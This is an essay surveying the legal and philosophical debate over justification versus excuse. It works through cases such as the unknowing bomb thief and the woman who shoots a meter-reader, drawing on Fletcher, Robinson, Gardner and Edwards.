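# Justification and Excuse in Criminal Law and Moral Philosophy

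## What justification and excuse mean

Justification and excuse are two ways of answering an accusation without denying the act. Someone who pleads a justification says that the act was permissible in the circumstances, though it caused harm or danger. Someone who pleads an excuse admits that the act was wrongful but denies some or all of the blame for it. People make both pleas in criminal trials and in ordinary quarrels, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about how to distinguish them and what depends on the distinction.

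Milhizer (2004), in *Justification and Excuse*, imagines a mother in two emergencies. In one, fire has trapped her son in a house, and she breaks into a hardware store for tools to get him out. In the other, a kidnapper has her son, and she robs the store because the kidnapper demands it in exchange for the boy's return. Milhizer calls the trespass justified and the robbery excused. The contrast is not entirely clear, because a robbery that saves a child's life may also do more good than harm, as Milhizer concedes in a footnote. But the excuse doesn't depend on the robbery doing more good than harm. The mother might still be excused if the kidnapper threatened to cut off her son's hand unless she cut off a stranger's hand, or even two hands and an arm. Nobody could call that the better outcome, but one can still doubt that she deserves punishment.

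In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin wrote that when we justify what we did, "we accept responsibility but deny that it was bad"; when we excuse it, we admit that it was bad but deny some or all of the responsibility. In his example, someone drops a tea-tray. This was justified if the crash headed off an emotional outburst, but only excusable if it happened because of a wasp. Austin thought everyday speech sometimes blurs the two. A man who says he was provoked may mean that rage overcame him or that the insult entitled him to hit back, and it can be unclear which. Most excuses also reduce blame without removing it. Someone who breaks a dish and pleads clumsiness is still to blame, but for something milder.

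Criminal lawyers need a more structured account, and the American scholar George Fletcher gives one in his encyclopedia entry *Justification*. He asks three questions in a fixed order: did the act violate a valid norm of the criminal law, was the violation unjustified, and is the person accountable for it? If the answer to any of them is no, the inquiry ends without liability. Killing a fly violates no norm, so it needs no defence. Killing an attacker in necessary self-defence violates the norm against homicide but is justified. An insane person who injures an innocent person violates a norm without justification but is not accountable for it.

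Fletcher's companion entry, *Excuse*, gives a reason for keeping the last two questions apart. Justifications belong to rules for the public, so anyone who knows the circumstances may act on them, and anyone else may join in. Excuses belong to rules for judges and juries, who decide afterwards whether to hold a person accountable. Fingarette illustrates the difference in *Rethinking Criminal Law Excuses*, a 1980 review of Fletcher's main book. A person can sensibly think "I am under attack, so I may kill," but not "I am insane and do not know what I am doing, so I may kill." Fingarette does think Fletcher overstates the point when he writes that excuses create no precedents for others to rely on. A court that excuses one defendant gives other courts a reason to excuse the next one in the same position. But would-be offenders cannot plan on being excused, because breaking the law in the expectation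 of an excuse shows that the act was not so involuntary.

The lesser-evils defence justifies breaking the law when doing so prevents a greater harm than it causes. Fletcher's example is taking a neighbour's car without permission to rush a sick child to hospital. Self-defence is also a justification, but simply weighing harms does not explain it, because nearly all Western legal systems permit deadly force to prevent a rape. Fletcher argues that the aggressor's interests count for less because he is in the wrong. He also defends the usual requirement that the danger be imminent. Without it, a citizen who thought the Alaska pipeline threatened the environment might blow it up based on his own assessment of costs and benefits, overruling the legislature.

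Duress is the defence that another person's threat led the defendant to commit the offence. Most lawyers class it as an excuse, though some treat it as a lesser-evils justification when the threatened harm is greater than the harm of the offence. Personal necessity is the excuse that natural circumstances, such as starvation, put more pressure on the defendant than anyone could fairly be expected to resist. Fletcher reports that German law has recognised this excuse since 1871, while English and American courts have resisted it.

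### What the two pleas are not

The word "defence" has what Paul Robinson, another American scholar of criminal law, calls a casual sense, which covers anything that would get a defendant acquitted, including an alibi. Robinson's 1982 article *Criminal Law Defenses* sorts these defences into five classes, which Husak (1992), in *Serial View of Criminal Law Defenses*, lists as failure of proof, offence modification, justification, excuse, and non-exculpatory public policy.

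Failure of proof is a denial of the offence: the defendant was elsewhere, did not cause the death, or did not intend it. An offence modification also denies the offence, by pointing to a limit on what the prohibition covers. For example, Gardner (2004) points out in *Fletcher on Offences and Defences* that murder at common law can happen only under "the Queen's peace", so a soldier who kills an enemy in battle does not need to plead the defence of the realm. Robinson says that conduct under an offence modification causes no harm that the law recognises, whereas justified conduct causes such a harm but averts a greater one.

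Diplomatic immunity determines only whether a court may try the case, and a diplomat who has it may have killed in cold blood. Robinson, Seaman and Sarahne (2024), in *Rethinking the Balance of Interests in Non-Exculpatory Defenses*, still distinguish justifications and excuses, which shield blameless defendants, from non-exculpatory defences, which bar liability on other grounds. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, agrees that justification and excuse are much more like each other than like immunity, because both exculpate, but adds that it has proved hard to say how their ways of exculpating differ.

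Insanity is more contentious. Robinson puts it among the excuses, and Fletcher calls it the paradigm of one. John Gardner, an Oxford professor of jurisprudence, thought it did not belong there. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law* he considers people who kill a spouse after years of abuse. Some plead self-defence, which is a justification. Some plead provocation, admitting that the killing was not the right thing to do but maintaining that it was a reasonable reaction. Others plead that the abuse had made them mentally ill. A defendant may well prefer to plead provocation even when the medical plea is likelier to succeed, because it lets her defend her own reasonableness, which the medical plea gives up. The medical plea is an exemption, a claim that the person could not be held to ordinary standards at all, as with infancy or insanity. Contrary to Austin, Gardner therefore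 thought that a person who offers an excuse asserts responsibility, by giving a reasoned account of what went wrong.

Unlike justification and excuse, mitigation leaves the person guilty and argues only for less blame or punishment. Courts recognise a short list of defences but accept a much wider range of mitigating factors, which Gardner describes as almost a free-for-all. A plea that failed as a defence can be raised again at sentencing. Gardner also points out that provocation, which lawyers call a "partial" defence to murder, is a complete defence to that charge but leaves the defendant open to conviction for manslaughter.

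Some cases are hard to classify. In Gardner's example, a fire engine runs a red light on the way to a fire and causes a serious accident. The driver may have acted rightly in an emergency or only understandably under pressure, perhaps depending on how fast he was going. Robinson presents his classes of defence as logically ordered, much as Fletcher does his questions. Husak objects that the definition of one type of defence should not specify its relation to the others. If Husak is right, a court could clear the driver without first deciding whether he was justified.

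The boundary between an offence and a defence also blurs when the charge is risk imposition, meaning exposing others to a chance of harm whether or not the harm occurs. Such charges often allege recklessness or negligence, and a defendant who says "I had good reason to take that risk" both offers a justification and denies having been reckless. Gardner explains this by treating recklessness and negligence as secondary wrongs, built on a simpler reason against the act. For example, a parent has a weighty reason not to take the children mountaineering, but a duty only not to do it recklessly. By giving a good reason for the trip, the parent answers the simpler objection and so defeats the charge of recklessness.

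### How the distinction was lost and recovered

The difference between the pleas once determined whether a killer kept his property. According to *Historical Overview*, a section of Joshua Dressler's textbook *Understanding Criminal Law*, early English courts acquitted the justified killer, while the excused killer faced a convicted felon's penalties, death and forfeiture, and could escape execution only through a pardon from the Crown. In Fletcher's account, the justified included innocent people who killed aggressors, who kept their goods under a statute of 1532 that protected them. The excused included a man caught up in a sudden brawl, or "chance medley", who retreated as far as he could and then killed rather than be killed. His plea, *se defendendo* ("in defending himself"), was available even if the dead man had not started the fight. It rested on his need to save himself, not on a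 claim that the killing was right. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, did not think such a man wholly blameless.

Over time the Crown came to grant these pardons as a formality, and a writ of restitution let the excused killer recover his property, though he could still be held in jail while he petitioned for both. Killing by pure accident was once classed as excusable homicide. Lawyers now treat accident as a denial that the killing was intentional or negligent, which leaves no offence to excuse. Today a successful plea of justification or excuse ends in acquittal, though a finding of insanity may lead to civil commitment.

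Lawyers stopped carefully distinguishing justification from excuse once both led to the same verdict, and Milhizer has collected examples. A Georgia statute declared that there was "no rational distinction between excusable and justifiable homicide". The English judges who in 1884 convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murdering a boy asked whether the killing could be "justified by some well-recognised excuse". The drafters of the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, doubted that the distinction was worth the difficulty of making it.

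Fletcher's *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978) reopened the matter, drawing heavily on German law. One example is a man who wrongly but reasonably believes that a stranger is attacking him, and injures the stranger. English and American lawyers had classed him with people who really are under attack. West German lawyers separated the two cases, and Fletcher agrees that the man is only excused, because a belief, however reasonable, cannot by itself create a right to injure someone innocent. Whether a person's reasons can create or defeat a justification is a separate and large dispute between Robinson's deeds theory, on which the facts alone decide, and the reasons theories of Fletcher and Gardner. German law also gave Fletcher a detailed treatment of excuses. Section 35 of the 1975 code combines duress and personal necessity in one provision, and it extends to people who act to save relatives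 or others close to them, but not strangers, on the view that helping a stranger is a free choice.

Chin (2009) criticises the revival, arguing that the distinction is irrelevant in practice. Gardner partly agrees, since the type of plea makes no difference to the verdict, but says the classification matters mainly for moral reasons, because a court ought to be able to explain why something counts as a defence.

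### Whether a justified act is still a wrong

Fletcher describes a justified act as a "nominal" violation of the law. If the violation is only nominal, a person who kills an attacker has done nothing wrong, and killing the attacker differs from killing a fly only in how the law is drafted. Gardner (2002), in *In Defence of Defences*, calls this the closure view: an action is wrong only if it is wrong after all the reasons for and against it are counted. He finds it in both Kant and the utilitarians. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took the same view when he called killing in self-defence an exception to the general rule.

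Kenneth Campbell's 1987 essay *Offence and Defence* makes an argument against this view, which Gardner later extended. Campbell held that the line between offences and justificatory defences follows the line between reasons against an act and reasons for it. The reasons against the act make it an offence, and a person who pleads a justification claims that the reasons for it are undefeated. But the reasons against the act remain even when they are defeated. Suppose someone kills a terrorist who is about to set off a bomb that will certainly kill dozens of people. The killing is permissible, and probably better than permissible. But as long as the law treats even the terrorist's life as having some value, there was a reason against the killing, and that reason remains afterwards. Campbell compares societies that recognised outlawry, where someone who killed an outlaw needed no defence because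 the outlaw's life had no value in law, so there was no reason against the killing.

Gardner calls this the remainders thesis: a justified action leaves a remainder of reasons that the person regrettably did not conform to. *Justification as Excuse Plus* (2025) still uses the idea, starting from the premise that an act needs justification only if there is reason not to perform it.

Campbell's proposal also explains why English law treats consent differently in rape and in assault, a difference that had looked like an accident of drafting. The absence of consent is part of the offence of rape, but in assault occasioning actual bodily harm, on Gardner's account, consent works as a defence where it works at all. Campbell's explanation is that there is a general reason against injuring people, even willing ones, but no general reason against sexual intercourse. Anyone who denies that there is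 a general reason against injuring willing people ought to make the absence of consent part of the definition of assault, as Lords Mustill and Slynn did when they dissented in *Brown*, the 1993 House of Lords case on sadomasochism. Fletcher draws much the same distinction by asking whether we sense that harm has occurred. When the person consents, we see surgery as a cooperative good, but we still see a beating as a harm.

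Gardner found that Fletcher wavers on whether he agrees with Campbell. Fletcher writes that justifications are licences to violate a prohibition, which suggests a real violation, and that killing in self-defence leaves a sense of regret. But he also calls justified acts exceptions to the norm, which suggests that there was nothing to violate. Gardner (1996), in *Justifications and Reasons*, compares two articles by Robinson, who has wavered too. In 1975 Robinson thought justified behaviour "not only tolerated but encouraged", but by 1982 he was writing that it causes "a legally recognised harm or evil" and that the law tolerates it only because of what it averts.

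Gardner's own account tries to explain why both ways of talking are tempting. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that a rule is a protected reason, meaning a reason to do something combined with a second reason not to act on some of the considerations against it. A cook who accepts the rule against chopping basil with metal has a reason not to use the knife, and also a reason to disregard the fact that the knife is nearest to hand. A legislature that creates a criminal offence intends to exclude every reason for committing it. When it adds a justificatory defence, it readmits some of those reasons, such as being under attack, and they then compete at their ordinary weight. Gardner calls this a cancelling permission. It cancels the prohibition's protection against those reasons but leaves the ordinary reason not to commit the offence in force. Fletcher's talk of an exception and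 his talk of a violation were therefore each half right. It also follows that a defendant who did not act on the readmitted reason cannot rely on it, which is why Gardner sides with the reasons theories.

Much of this is persuasive, but it does not quite establish that a justified act is a *wrong*. Campbell's terrorist shows that a reason against the act survives, but a person can regret a loss without having wronged anybody. Gardner goes further and holds that duties to apologise or make reparation often arise from fully justified wrongs. Yet in *Justifications and Reasons* he reserves the word "wrongdoing" for acts against a protected reason, and a cancelling permission removes the protection. His deeper argument is about luck. He thinks Kant and the utilitarians hoped that a person who reasoned perfectly could live a life without blemish, and he prefers the older, tragic view that someone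 can make no mistake and still do wrong. That is an attractive picture of human life, but it is less obvious that it should settle who owes what to whom. In what follows, "wrongful" means impermissible once every reason has been counted, so a justified act is never wrongful, though it may leave something to regret or repair. Where Gardner speaks of a justified wrong, he is using the word in his own sense.

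All these writers assume that legal justification follows moral permissibility fairly closely. Fingarette had already noticed a problem with this assumption in Fletcher, who defines a "wrongful act" formally, as a violation of a legal norm, and then treats it as deserving moral condemnation, while admitting that some offences are morally neutral. Berman (2003), in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, develops the problem into a thesis. He starts from the difference between conduct rules, which tell the public what to do, and decision rules, which tell officials how to judge. Dan-Cohen had earlier imagined a world in which the public knew only the conduct rules and only officials knew the decision rules. Berman draws the legal distinction without reference to morality, holding only that a justified act is not a crime, while an excused defendant has committed a crime but is not punishable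 for it.

On Berman's account, conduct can be legally justified without being morally justified. Suppose a state lets householders shoot fleeing burglars. The shooting is legally justified there, and someone who thinks it monstrous disagrees with the state's values but can't point to a conceptual mistake. Berman likewise regards the dispute between the deeds and reasons theories as a policy debate presented as conceptual analysis. The opposing ideal is the "mirror principle", which Edwards and Yusari Khaliliyeh describe as a popular picture of criminal law. It includes the claim that moral justifications should be legal justifications, but this is a standard for good law that a legislature can fail to meet.

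Berman's point is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer practical results directly from the labels, and people have inferred many. Fletcher holds that a suspect may not resist a lawful arrest, because the officer is justified, but that anyone may fight off an insane attacker, whose violence is at most excused. By the same reasoning, he holds that a bystander who shouts encouragement to an insane attacker can be an accomplice, because there was an unlawful act to assist. The parallel inference about compensation is that only an unlawful act creates a duty to compensate, and Gardner's discussion of reparation for justified wrongs directly challenges it. On condemnation, *Justification versus Excuse*, another section of Dressler's textbook, uses the example of a battered woman deciding whether to kill her abuser in his sleep. She needs to know whether the law approves of the act or would merely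 forgive it, and a court that uses the wrong label tells her something false.

The table gives these claims in their traditional form. The cases that follow test them.

| | If the act is justified | If the act is excused |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Nobody may use force to stop it | The victim and others may use force to stop it |
| Assistance | Anyone who knows the facts may help | A helper needs a defence of his or her own |
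| Compensation | The person owes nothing for the harm | The person may still owe compensation |
| Condemnation | Neither the act nor the person deserves it | The act deserves it; the person does not, or not fully |

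## Whether a thief who unknowingly prevents a bombing is justified

A thief steals a bag, unaware that it holds a bomb, and prevents a bombing by carrying it off. Robinson's *The Bomb Thief and the Theory of Justification* (1997) takes its title from this case. Anyone who knew about the bomb could have taken the bag and pleaded lesser evils, since losing a bag is a trivial harm compared with an explosion. But the thief thought he was committing an ordinary theft, and he would have done the same if the bag had held a towel and a sandwich.

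English judges faced this problem in *R v Dadson* (1850). Dadson, a constable, shot a fleeing man who was committing a felony. The felony would have made the shooting lawful, but it "was not known to the prisoner [Dadson] at the time", and the court held that he was not justified. Westen (2018) quotes the ruling in *Unwitting Justification* but defends the opposite view.

Robinson and Fletcher began arguing in 1975, in two articles in the same law review, about whether people like Dadson are justified. Robinson thought the facts alone should decide this. Fletcher replied in "The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason". Two decades later, Gardner proposed a stricter requirement for justification than the one Fletcher usually defends.

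### The deed, the knowledge and the motive

On Robinson's deeds theory, the thief is justified. The law forbids theft because of the harm it does, and it makes an exception when a theft averts a greater harm. Whether this theft did so depends on the bomb, not on what the thief knew. In *Competing Theories of Justification* (1996), Robinson argues that this approach gives fairer verdicts, closer to most people's sense of justice. He would prefer it even if the verdicts were identical, because it separates questions that the reasons theories conflate and makes it clearer to the public what they may do. He develops the last point in *Objective Versus Subjective Justification* (2009), arguing that because a justification serves as advance notice of an exception to a prohibition, courts should call conduct justified only if we want other people to do the same in future.

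The thief can be justified and still be punished. Schopp (1993), in *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions*, reports Robinson's view that such a person is guilty of a criminal attempt. The thief did everything he thought necessary to commit an unjustified theft. He was mistaken about the circumstances, much like a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket.

The argument about guiding the public is weaker here than it seems, because nobody can deliberately follow a rule that permits taking a bag that, unknown to the taker, holds a bomb. Anyone who relies on the rule when deciding to take the bag already knows about the bomb, and Fletcher and Gardner would also let that person take it. The theories disagree only about how a court should treat someone who never had the exception in mind. Robinson's argument about harm is stronger. If the criminal law exists to prevent harm, it is odd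 to convict a man for a theft that the people near the bag would have wanted him to commit.

According to Schopp, Fletcher holds that a justification exonerates someone who has violated a general prohibition, and that only a person who knew of the justifying facts deserves this. Robinson answers that American law shows no consensus on the question. The few cases divide about equally, and although the Model Penal Code defines justifications by what the defendant believed, he thinks its drafters meant to cover people who were mistaken about the justifying facts rather than to exclude people who were unaware of them.

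Robinson and another American critic, Joshua Dressler, also object that knowledge is a poor measure of what anyone deserves. Suppose a man learns of facts that would entitle him to shoot an enemy he has long hated. He doesn't care about those facts, but he takes the opportunity to shoot. He has the knowledge Fletcher requires, and it is hard to see why he deserves better than the thief. In some passages Fletcher seems to require the right motive as well, which would deny this man a justification.

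Kent Greenawalt thinks such cases show that justification and excuse cannot be sharply separated. In his example, Ann attacks Ben out of hatred, unaware that he is setting a bomb in a crowded place. Her act seems justified if we consider its consequences, but not if we consider what she did and why, and she has no excuse. Greenawalt concludes that the attack was warranted but that Ann was wrong to make it. He took a stricter view in an earlier article, which Hurd (1999) quotes at length in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*. In that article, Sue shoots David a split second after he has begun, unnoticed, to draw a gun on her, and Greenawalt denies her the plea of self-defence because she was unaware of the relevant facts.

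Gardner separates two kinds of reason. A guiding reason is a fact that really counts for or against an act, and an explanatory reason is the consideration that moved the person to do it. An act is justified only if there is an undefeated reason for it, meaning one that the reasons against it neither outweigh nor exclude, and the person acted for that reason. On Gardner's reading of *Dadson*, the fact that Waters was a felon was a guiding reason to shoot, but Dadson could not have acted for that reason because he didn't know it. Gardner therefore requires the person to know of the reason, but knowing of it without acting for it isn't enough.

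Gardner argues that reasons can guide people only by motivating them, and that anyone who wants to act rightly should look for an undefeated reason and act on it. Someone who cites a reason he didn't act on must still say what he did act on, and if that reason was adequate, the other adds nothing. Harmful side effects therefore count against an act, but benefits count in its favour only if the person acted for their sake, so the lives the thief saved don't help justify what he did. Gardner accepts even a banal reason if it is undefeated, and he treats whether the person deserves credit as a separate question.

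Gardner holds that a person is justified only if he acts for an undefeated reason, and he defends this principle as a policy that makes right action more likely. But the thief's act was right on the facts. If the principle exists to produce right acts, the fact that the thief ignored it seems a doubtful reason for condemning one. Banal reasons raise a second difficulty. Suppose the bag held cash as well as the bomb. Gardner holds that when the reasons for an act prevail, all of them are undefeated, including the trivial ones, so a thief who wanted the cash would have acted for an undefeated reason. Gardner avoids this result with his idea of a cancelling permission, under which the lesser-evils defence readmits the prevention of harm as a reason for breaking the law, but not the thief's profit. The thief's defence therefore fails because the law does not readmit profit as a reason, and the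 general principle about acting for reasons would not have been enough to defeat it.

Motive matters only where there is something to justify. A man who sneaks off with an umbrella that turns out to be his own has not stolen it, whatever he believed, because an element of theft is missing. Gardner cites *Deller* (1952) as the standard contrast with *Dadson*, and he admits that no general test distinguishes the two kinds of case. A legislature could define theft so that it never covered taking a bomb out of a crowd, and the thief's ignorance would then not matter. Gardner replies that a legal system that did this for every defence would be ignoring justification, not adopting an objective theory of it, and that its offences would become either too rigid or too vague.

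### Theft or attempted theft

Since Robinson would still convict the thief of an attempt, the theories differ fairly little in practice. Westen illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff. Jill shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she doesn't like his nose. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder a business rival, and shooting him was the only way to prevent it. Under the Model Penal Code, a person attempts a crime by acting with the state of mind that the crime requires and in the belief that the act will cause the forbidden result. Jill meets that definition whichever theory of justification her state adopts. The remaining dispute is whether to convict her of murder or attempted murder, which matters because legal systems everywhere punish at least some failed attempts less severely than completed crimes.

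Westen draws on Plato's *Laws* to explain why failed crimes are punished less than completed ones. A would-be killer who fails deserves as much punishment as one who succeeds, but the community is rightly relieved that the victim is alive and may express its relief by imposing less than the full penalty. A community that knew all the facts would also have wanted Jill to shoot, and would have wanted Jack to burn Jane's cornfield, because his malicious act unknowingly created the firebreak that saved the town. On this reasoning, the bomb thief should be treated like people whose crimes failed.

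Another of Westen's cases suggests, however, that a community can regret a permissible act. A bomber crew on a humanitarian mission has killed some animals on its first pass over a target. Five furious villagers fire at the plane when it returns. They don't know that the second run would have killed them as a side effect, or that it would have saved a hundred innocent civilians. Westen is inclined to think that villagers who knew they were in danger could permissibly have defended themselves. Even so, the community may regret that these villagers brought the plane down. If both judgments are right, Plato's reasoning can't determine which acts are justified, though it may still explain how severely to punish.

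The attempt solution also leaves a gap, because most American jurisdictions limit attempt liability to people who act with purpose or knowledge. Someone who recklessly injures a stranger, and so unknowingly prevents a massacre, may not be guilty of an attempt. Many of those jurisdictions could convict some of these people of reckless endangerment, but a court applying the deeds theory might have to acquit the rest.

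### The defender who is wrong about the attack

In the reverse case, a woman sees a man circling her house and reasonably believes that he has come to kill her and that only shooting him will stop him. She shoots, but the man was there to read the meter. Unlike the thief, who did not know that he was preventing a bombing, she acted on a reasonable belief that was false.

Fletcher, Robinson and Gardner all say that someone who uses force because she reasonably but wrongly believes she is being attacked is excused, not justified. Fletcher worries that two people could otherwise both be justified in fighting each other. Suppose X reasonably but wrongly thinks that Y is attacking him, and hits her. Y doesn't know about his mistake, reasonably takes him for an aggressor, and hits back. If a reasonable belief were enough for justification, the law would permit both of them to fight, and a police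 officer who separated them would be interfering with justified conduct.

Robinson classifies the shooting the same way under his test of future conduct, since we don't want people to shoot meter-readers. His argument about guidance is stronger here than in the thief's case. A court that called the shooting justified would seem to tell the public that killing such a man is acceptable, when the court means only that it will not punish a person who was blamelessly deceived.

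For Gardner, the woman had an explanatory reason for killing the meter-reader but no guiding reason, because nothing about him counted in favour of killing him. She can still justify her belief that the killing was justified, and justifying that belief excuses the act. This explains why the criminal law has traditionally required mistakes to be reasonable. A belief that comes from prejudice, gullibility or superstition is not justified, so it can't support an excuse. *Williams* and *Beckford*, both reported in 1987, dropped the reasonableness requirement for self-defence. Gardner thinks these decisions make sense only if the absence of self-defence is an unstated element of every offence, a rule he calls absurd.

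Greenawalt would call the woman justified. He argues that in ordinary speech a person is justified if she has good reasons for what she believes and does, and an act is "warranted" if good reasons supported it when she acted. His most persuasive example is a firefighter who burns down a row of houses to make a firebreak, reasonably believing that nothing else will save the town. The forest fire then burns out before it reaches the ruins, but few people would say that the firefighter did wrong. Greenawalt also describes Megan, whom the police arrest for murder on powerful evidence and a warrant that a judge has properly issued. The officer is justified in arresting her even though she is in fact innocent.

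Dressler reaches a similar conclusion by setting a lower standard for justification. Fletcher maintains that justified conduct is right. His critics answer that the criminal law sets a minimum standard and often permits what is merely tolerable. Greenawalt cites the rule that lets people kill an attacker in their own homes even when they could safely retreat, though retreating would be morally better. The law also allows deadly force against an innocent aggressor. Dressler thinks a court should be able to call conduct justified without deciding whether it was admirable or only tolerable. On this view, calling the woman justified need not mean that the shooting was admirable.

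Hurd defends the older classification against Greenawalt, her former teacher. She thinks the law should not take a word's meaning from "daily gossip" when gossip blurs a distinction the law needs. For Hurd, wrongdoing means doing what the best moral theory forbids, and it depends on what actually happens. Culpability depends on what the person intended, knew or should have inferred. By this reasoning, the woman did wrong without being culpable, and the bomb thief was culpable without doing wrong. Hurd can therefore draw the firm line that Greenawalt thought impossible. Greenawalt admits that his own test is imprecise and can justify both sides of a fight.

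Still, the firefighter case is a problem for Robinson as well as for Hurd. Robinson asks whether we want other people to do the same in future, and the answer depends on how we describe what the firefighter did. Although we don't want anyone to burn houses when the fire is about to die out, we do want firefighters to burn them when all the evidence indicates that the town will otherwise be lost, and a fire service would train its recruits to do so. People can only follow rules on the evidence they have. This matters most when someone imposes a risk, because the case for acting must then rest on an estimate, as it does for AI firms that may be mistaken about their effect on total risk.

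The arrest is easier to explain without accepting Greenawalt's conclusion. The law can treat the warrant, which is real, as what justifies the officer, rather than Megan's guilt. The appearance of an attack need not justify the woman in the same way, because the arrest depends on a judge's prior decision and Megan can still establish her innocence. The meter-reader had no hearing, is dead, and did nothing to lose his right not to be shot. Calling the woman excused recognizes that right without blaming her.

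### What ordinary people think

Both sides of this debate have claimed that ordinary people agree with them. Robinson and Darley's *Testing Competing Theories of Justification* (1998) tested these claims experimentally and found lay intuitions consistent with the deeds theory and inconsistent with the reasons theory, under which a person has the defence for acting for the right reason. This finding is especially awkward for Greenawalt, because he relies so much on how people ordinarily talk. It is less awkward for Hurd, who agrees with the result and does not think ordinary usage should settle the matter anyway.

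How much the finding proves depends on which judgments people were making. In separate research, Robinson and Darley found that lay people accept modern criminal codes' broad view of criminal liability, which is based on the person's state of mind, but want the amount of punishment to depend on the harm done, as it did under the older common law. Someone with both intuitions would convict the bomb thief of something but punish him less than an ordinary thief. Robinson would expect this, since he treats the thief as guilty of an attempt. But Westen's community would also punish the thief less, out of relief that nobody was blown up, while thinking that he deserved the full penalty. A follower of Gardner could accept the lighter punishment too, by treating the good outcome as mitigation. Preferences about punishment are evidence for a sentencing policy, but they can't by themselves establish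 that the theft was permissible.

### Edwards's proposal

In *Justification as Excuse Plus*, James Edwards proposes that a person has a justification only if there is an undefeated reason for the act and the person would have had an excuse if that reason had been absent. He calls this view Excuse+. Gardner had moved to much the same position by 2010, though he also kept his requirement that the person act for the undefeated reason.

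Edwards illustrates the proposal with an example he already used in *Justification and Motivation* (2023). A doctor performs laser eye surgery to improve a patient's sight. She doesn't believe that the patient has consented, but she thinks the improvement is reason enough to operate. In fact the patient has consented, which removes the objection to operating, so her reason, better eyesight, is undefeated. On the deeds theory she is justified. She also satisfies Gardner's original test, because she acted for that reason. But she would have operated even if the patient had refused, and she would then have had no excuse. Edwards concludes that she has no justification.

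The example exposes a gap in Gardner's original account, and the criminal law theorist Andrew Simester gives a more violent example. An attacker rushes at a woman, meaning to push her aside and stab the man behind her. She doesn't know the man is there, and she kills the attacker to save herself from a minor injury. Saving the man's life is reason enough to kill. If the reasons in favour of killing prevail together, her trivial reason is undefeated too, and because she acted for it, she is justified under Gardner's test.

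Simester's remedy is to require that the person's reason for acting be, by itself, at least as weighty as the reasons against. Edwards uses made-up weights to show that someone can still pass this test by luck. Suppose a person has a selfish reason of weight 11 for an act, and there is a real reason of weight 10 against it. All the evidence also points to another reason against it, of weight 100, which doesn't exist. The person believes in all three reasons and acts anyway. The act passes Simester's test because the selfish reason outweighs the only real reason against it, although the person has shown gross disregard for others and was merely lucky. Edwards thinks that luck can determine whether an act succeeds but not whether the person was at fault.

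Simester offers a possible counterexample from an English case in which doctors sought permission to separate conjoined twins. The operation would kill one twin at once, but without it both would die. Simester says that the surgeons were justified, and that without a justification they would have had no excuse. Edwards changes the case by supposing that the stronger twin had an undetectable allergy to an antibiotic used in the operation, so that the operation killed both twins. The surgeons would then have no justification, but they would be excused because nobody could fault them for trying. Edwards's two conditions give the right answer in both versions.

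The theories classify the two main cases as follows. Greenawalt's and Dressler's entries on the thief extend what they wrote about people in similar situations.

| Theory | The thief who takes the bomb | The woman who shoots the meter-reader |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson | Justified, but guilty of an attempt | Excused |
| Hurd | Justified, but culpable | Excused |
| Fletcher | Not justified, because he did not know of the bomb | Excused |
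| Gardner | Not justified, because he did not act to prevent the explosion | Excused |
| Greenawalt | No clear answer: the act may be warranted, but he was wrong to do it | Justified, because her belief was reasonable |
| Dressler | Justified, because the theft prevented more harm than it did | Justified, because what she did was tolerable |
| Edwards | Not justified, because without the bomb he would have no excuse | Excused |

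If Edwards is right, a criminal court never needs to tell a justification from an excuse to reach its verdict, assuming it should acquit a defendant who has either. On his proposal, everyone with a justification also meets the conditions for an excuse, so the court need only decide whether the defendant's reasoning met the standard that others could fairly expect. If the man outside had really been a killer, the woman at the window would be justified instead of excused, but the jury would acquit her on the same evidence about what she saw and believed. Under the deeds theory, by contrast, there are two separate grounds for acquittal, and one of them applies to the thief without anyone examining his reasoning.

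Edwards's view also reverses Gardner's order of explanation. Gardner defined an excuse through justification, as a justified belief that one's act is justified. If every justification in turn requires a possible excuse, the definitions become circular. Edwards avoids this by requiring only a blameless belief for an excuse, since someone can believe a thing without adequate grounds and still not be at fault for believing it.

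The proposal depends on the premise that courts should convict people who are at fault and acquit people who are not. Edwards argues for the consequences of that premise more than for the premise itself. Someone who thinks the state should never convict a person for an act that wasn't wrongful can reject it, and will want the thief acquitted of theft. The premise also gives less guidance than it seems to on whether to convict the thief of theft or attempted theft. If fault can't depend on luck, a would-be killer whose gun misfires is as much at fault as one whose gun works, yet the law punishes the successful killer more. The thief's fault explains why he should be convicted of something, but the law already considers more than fault when it decides which crime to convict him of.

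### Outside the verdict

One objection to convicting the thief of theft is that English law lets anyone use reasonable force to prevent a crime. If the taking is a crime, a bystander who knows about the bomb could apparently wrestle the bag from the thief and put it back in the crowd. Edwards answers that force is reasonable only if the person using it has an undefeated reason to do so. Every reason to remove the bomb is also a reason not to stop its removal, so the bystander must let the thief go, even though the thief will have no defence at his trial.

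That answer is convincing, and it undermines the usual inference from the defendant's plea to what other people may do. On Edwards's view, the thief has neither a justification nor an excuse, yet nobody who knows the facts may stop him. A person who sees the wires and helps him carry the bag away has a justification of her own, whatever the thief had in mind. Robinson was therefore right that the facts matter to people who resist or assist, but they can matter in this way even if the thief himself lacks the defence. Edwards separates two senses of justification. In the broad sense, an act is justified if it is permissible. In the narrower sense that concerns him, the person must have an adequate positive case for having done it. Taking the bag can therefore be permissible even though the thief has no such case.

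Edwards thinks that, for the defendant, the difference between justification and excuse is the difference between success and competent failure. Surgeons who lose both patients to an undetectable allergy reasoned as well as surgeons who save one, but they would much rather have saved one, and not because anyone blames them. Gardner adds that defendants have an interest in showing a court that they acted rightly as well as reasonably, which he takes as a reason for the law to keep the two pleas separate.

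The meter-reader's family also has an interest in whether the court thinks he was a killer or an innocent man, and they can't learn this from an acquittal. On Edwards's view, the jury can acquit the woman without deciding which he was, so the court needs some reason other than the verdict to make that finding if the public record is to clear his name. Robinson and Darley discuss changing the forms in which juries return acquittals, and a form that distinguished justified from excused killings would give the jury such a reason.

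## Whether killing a shipmate to survive can be justified or only excused

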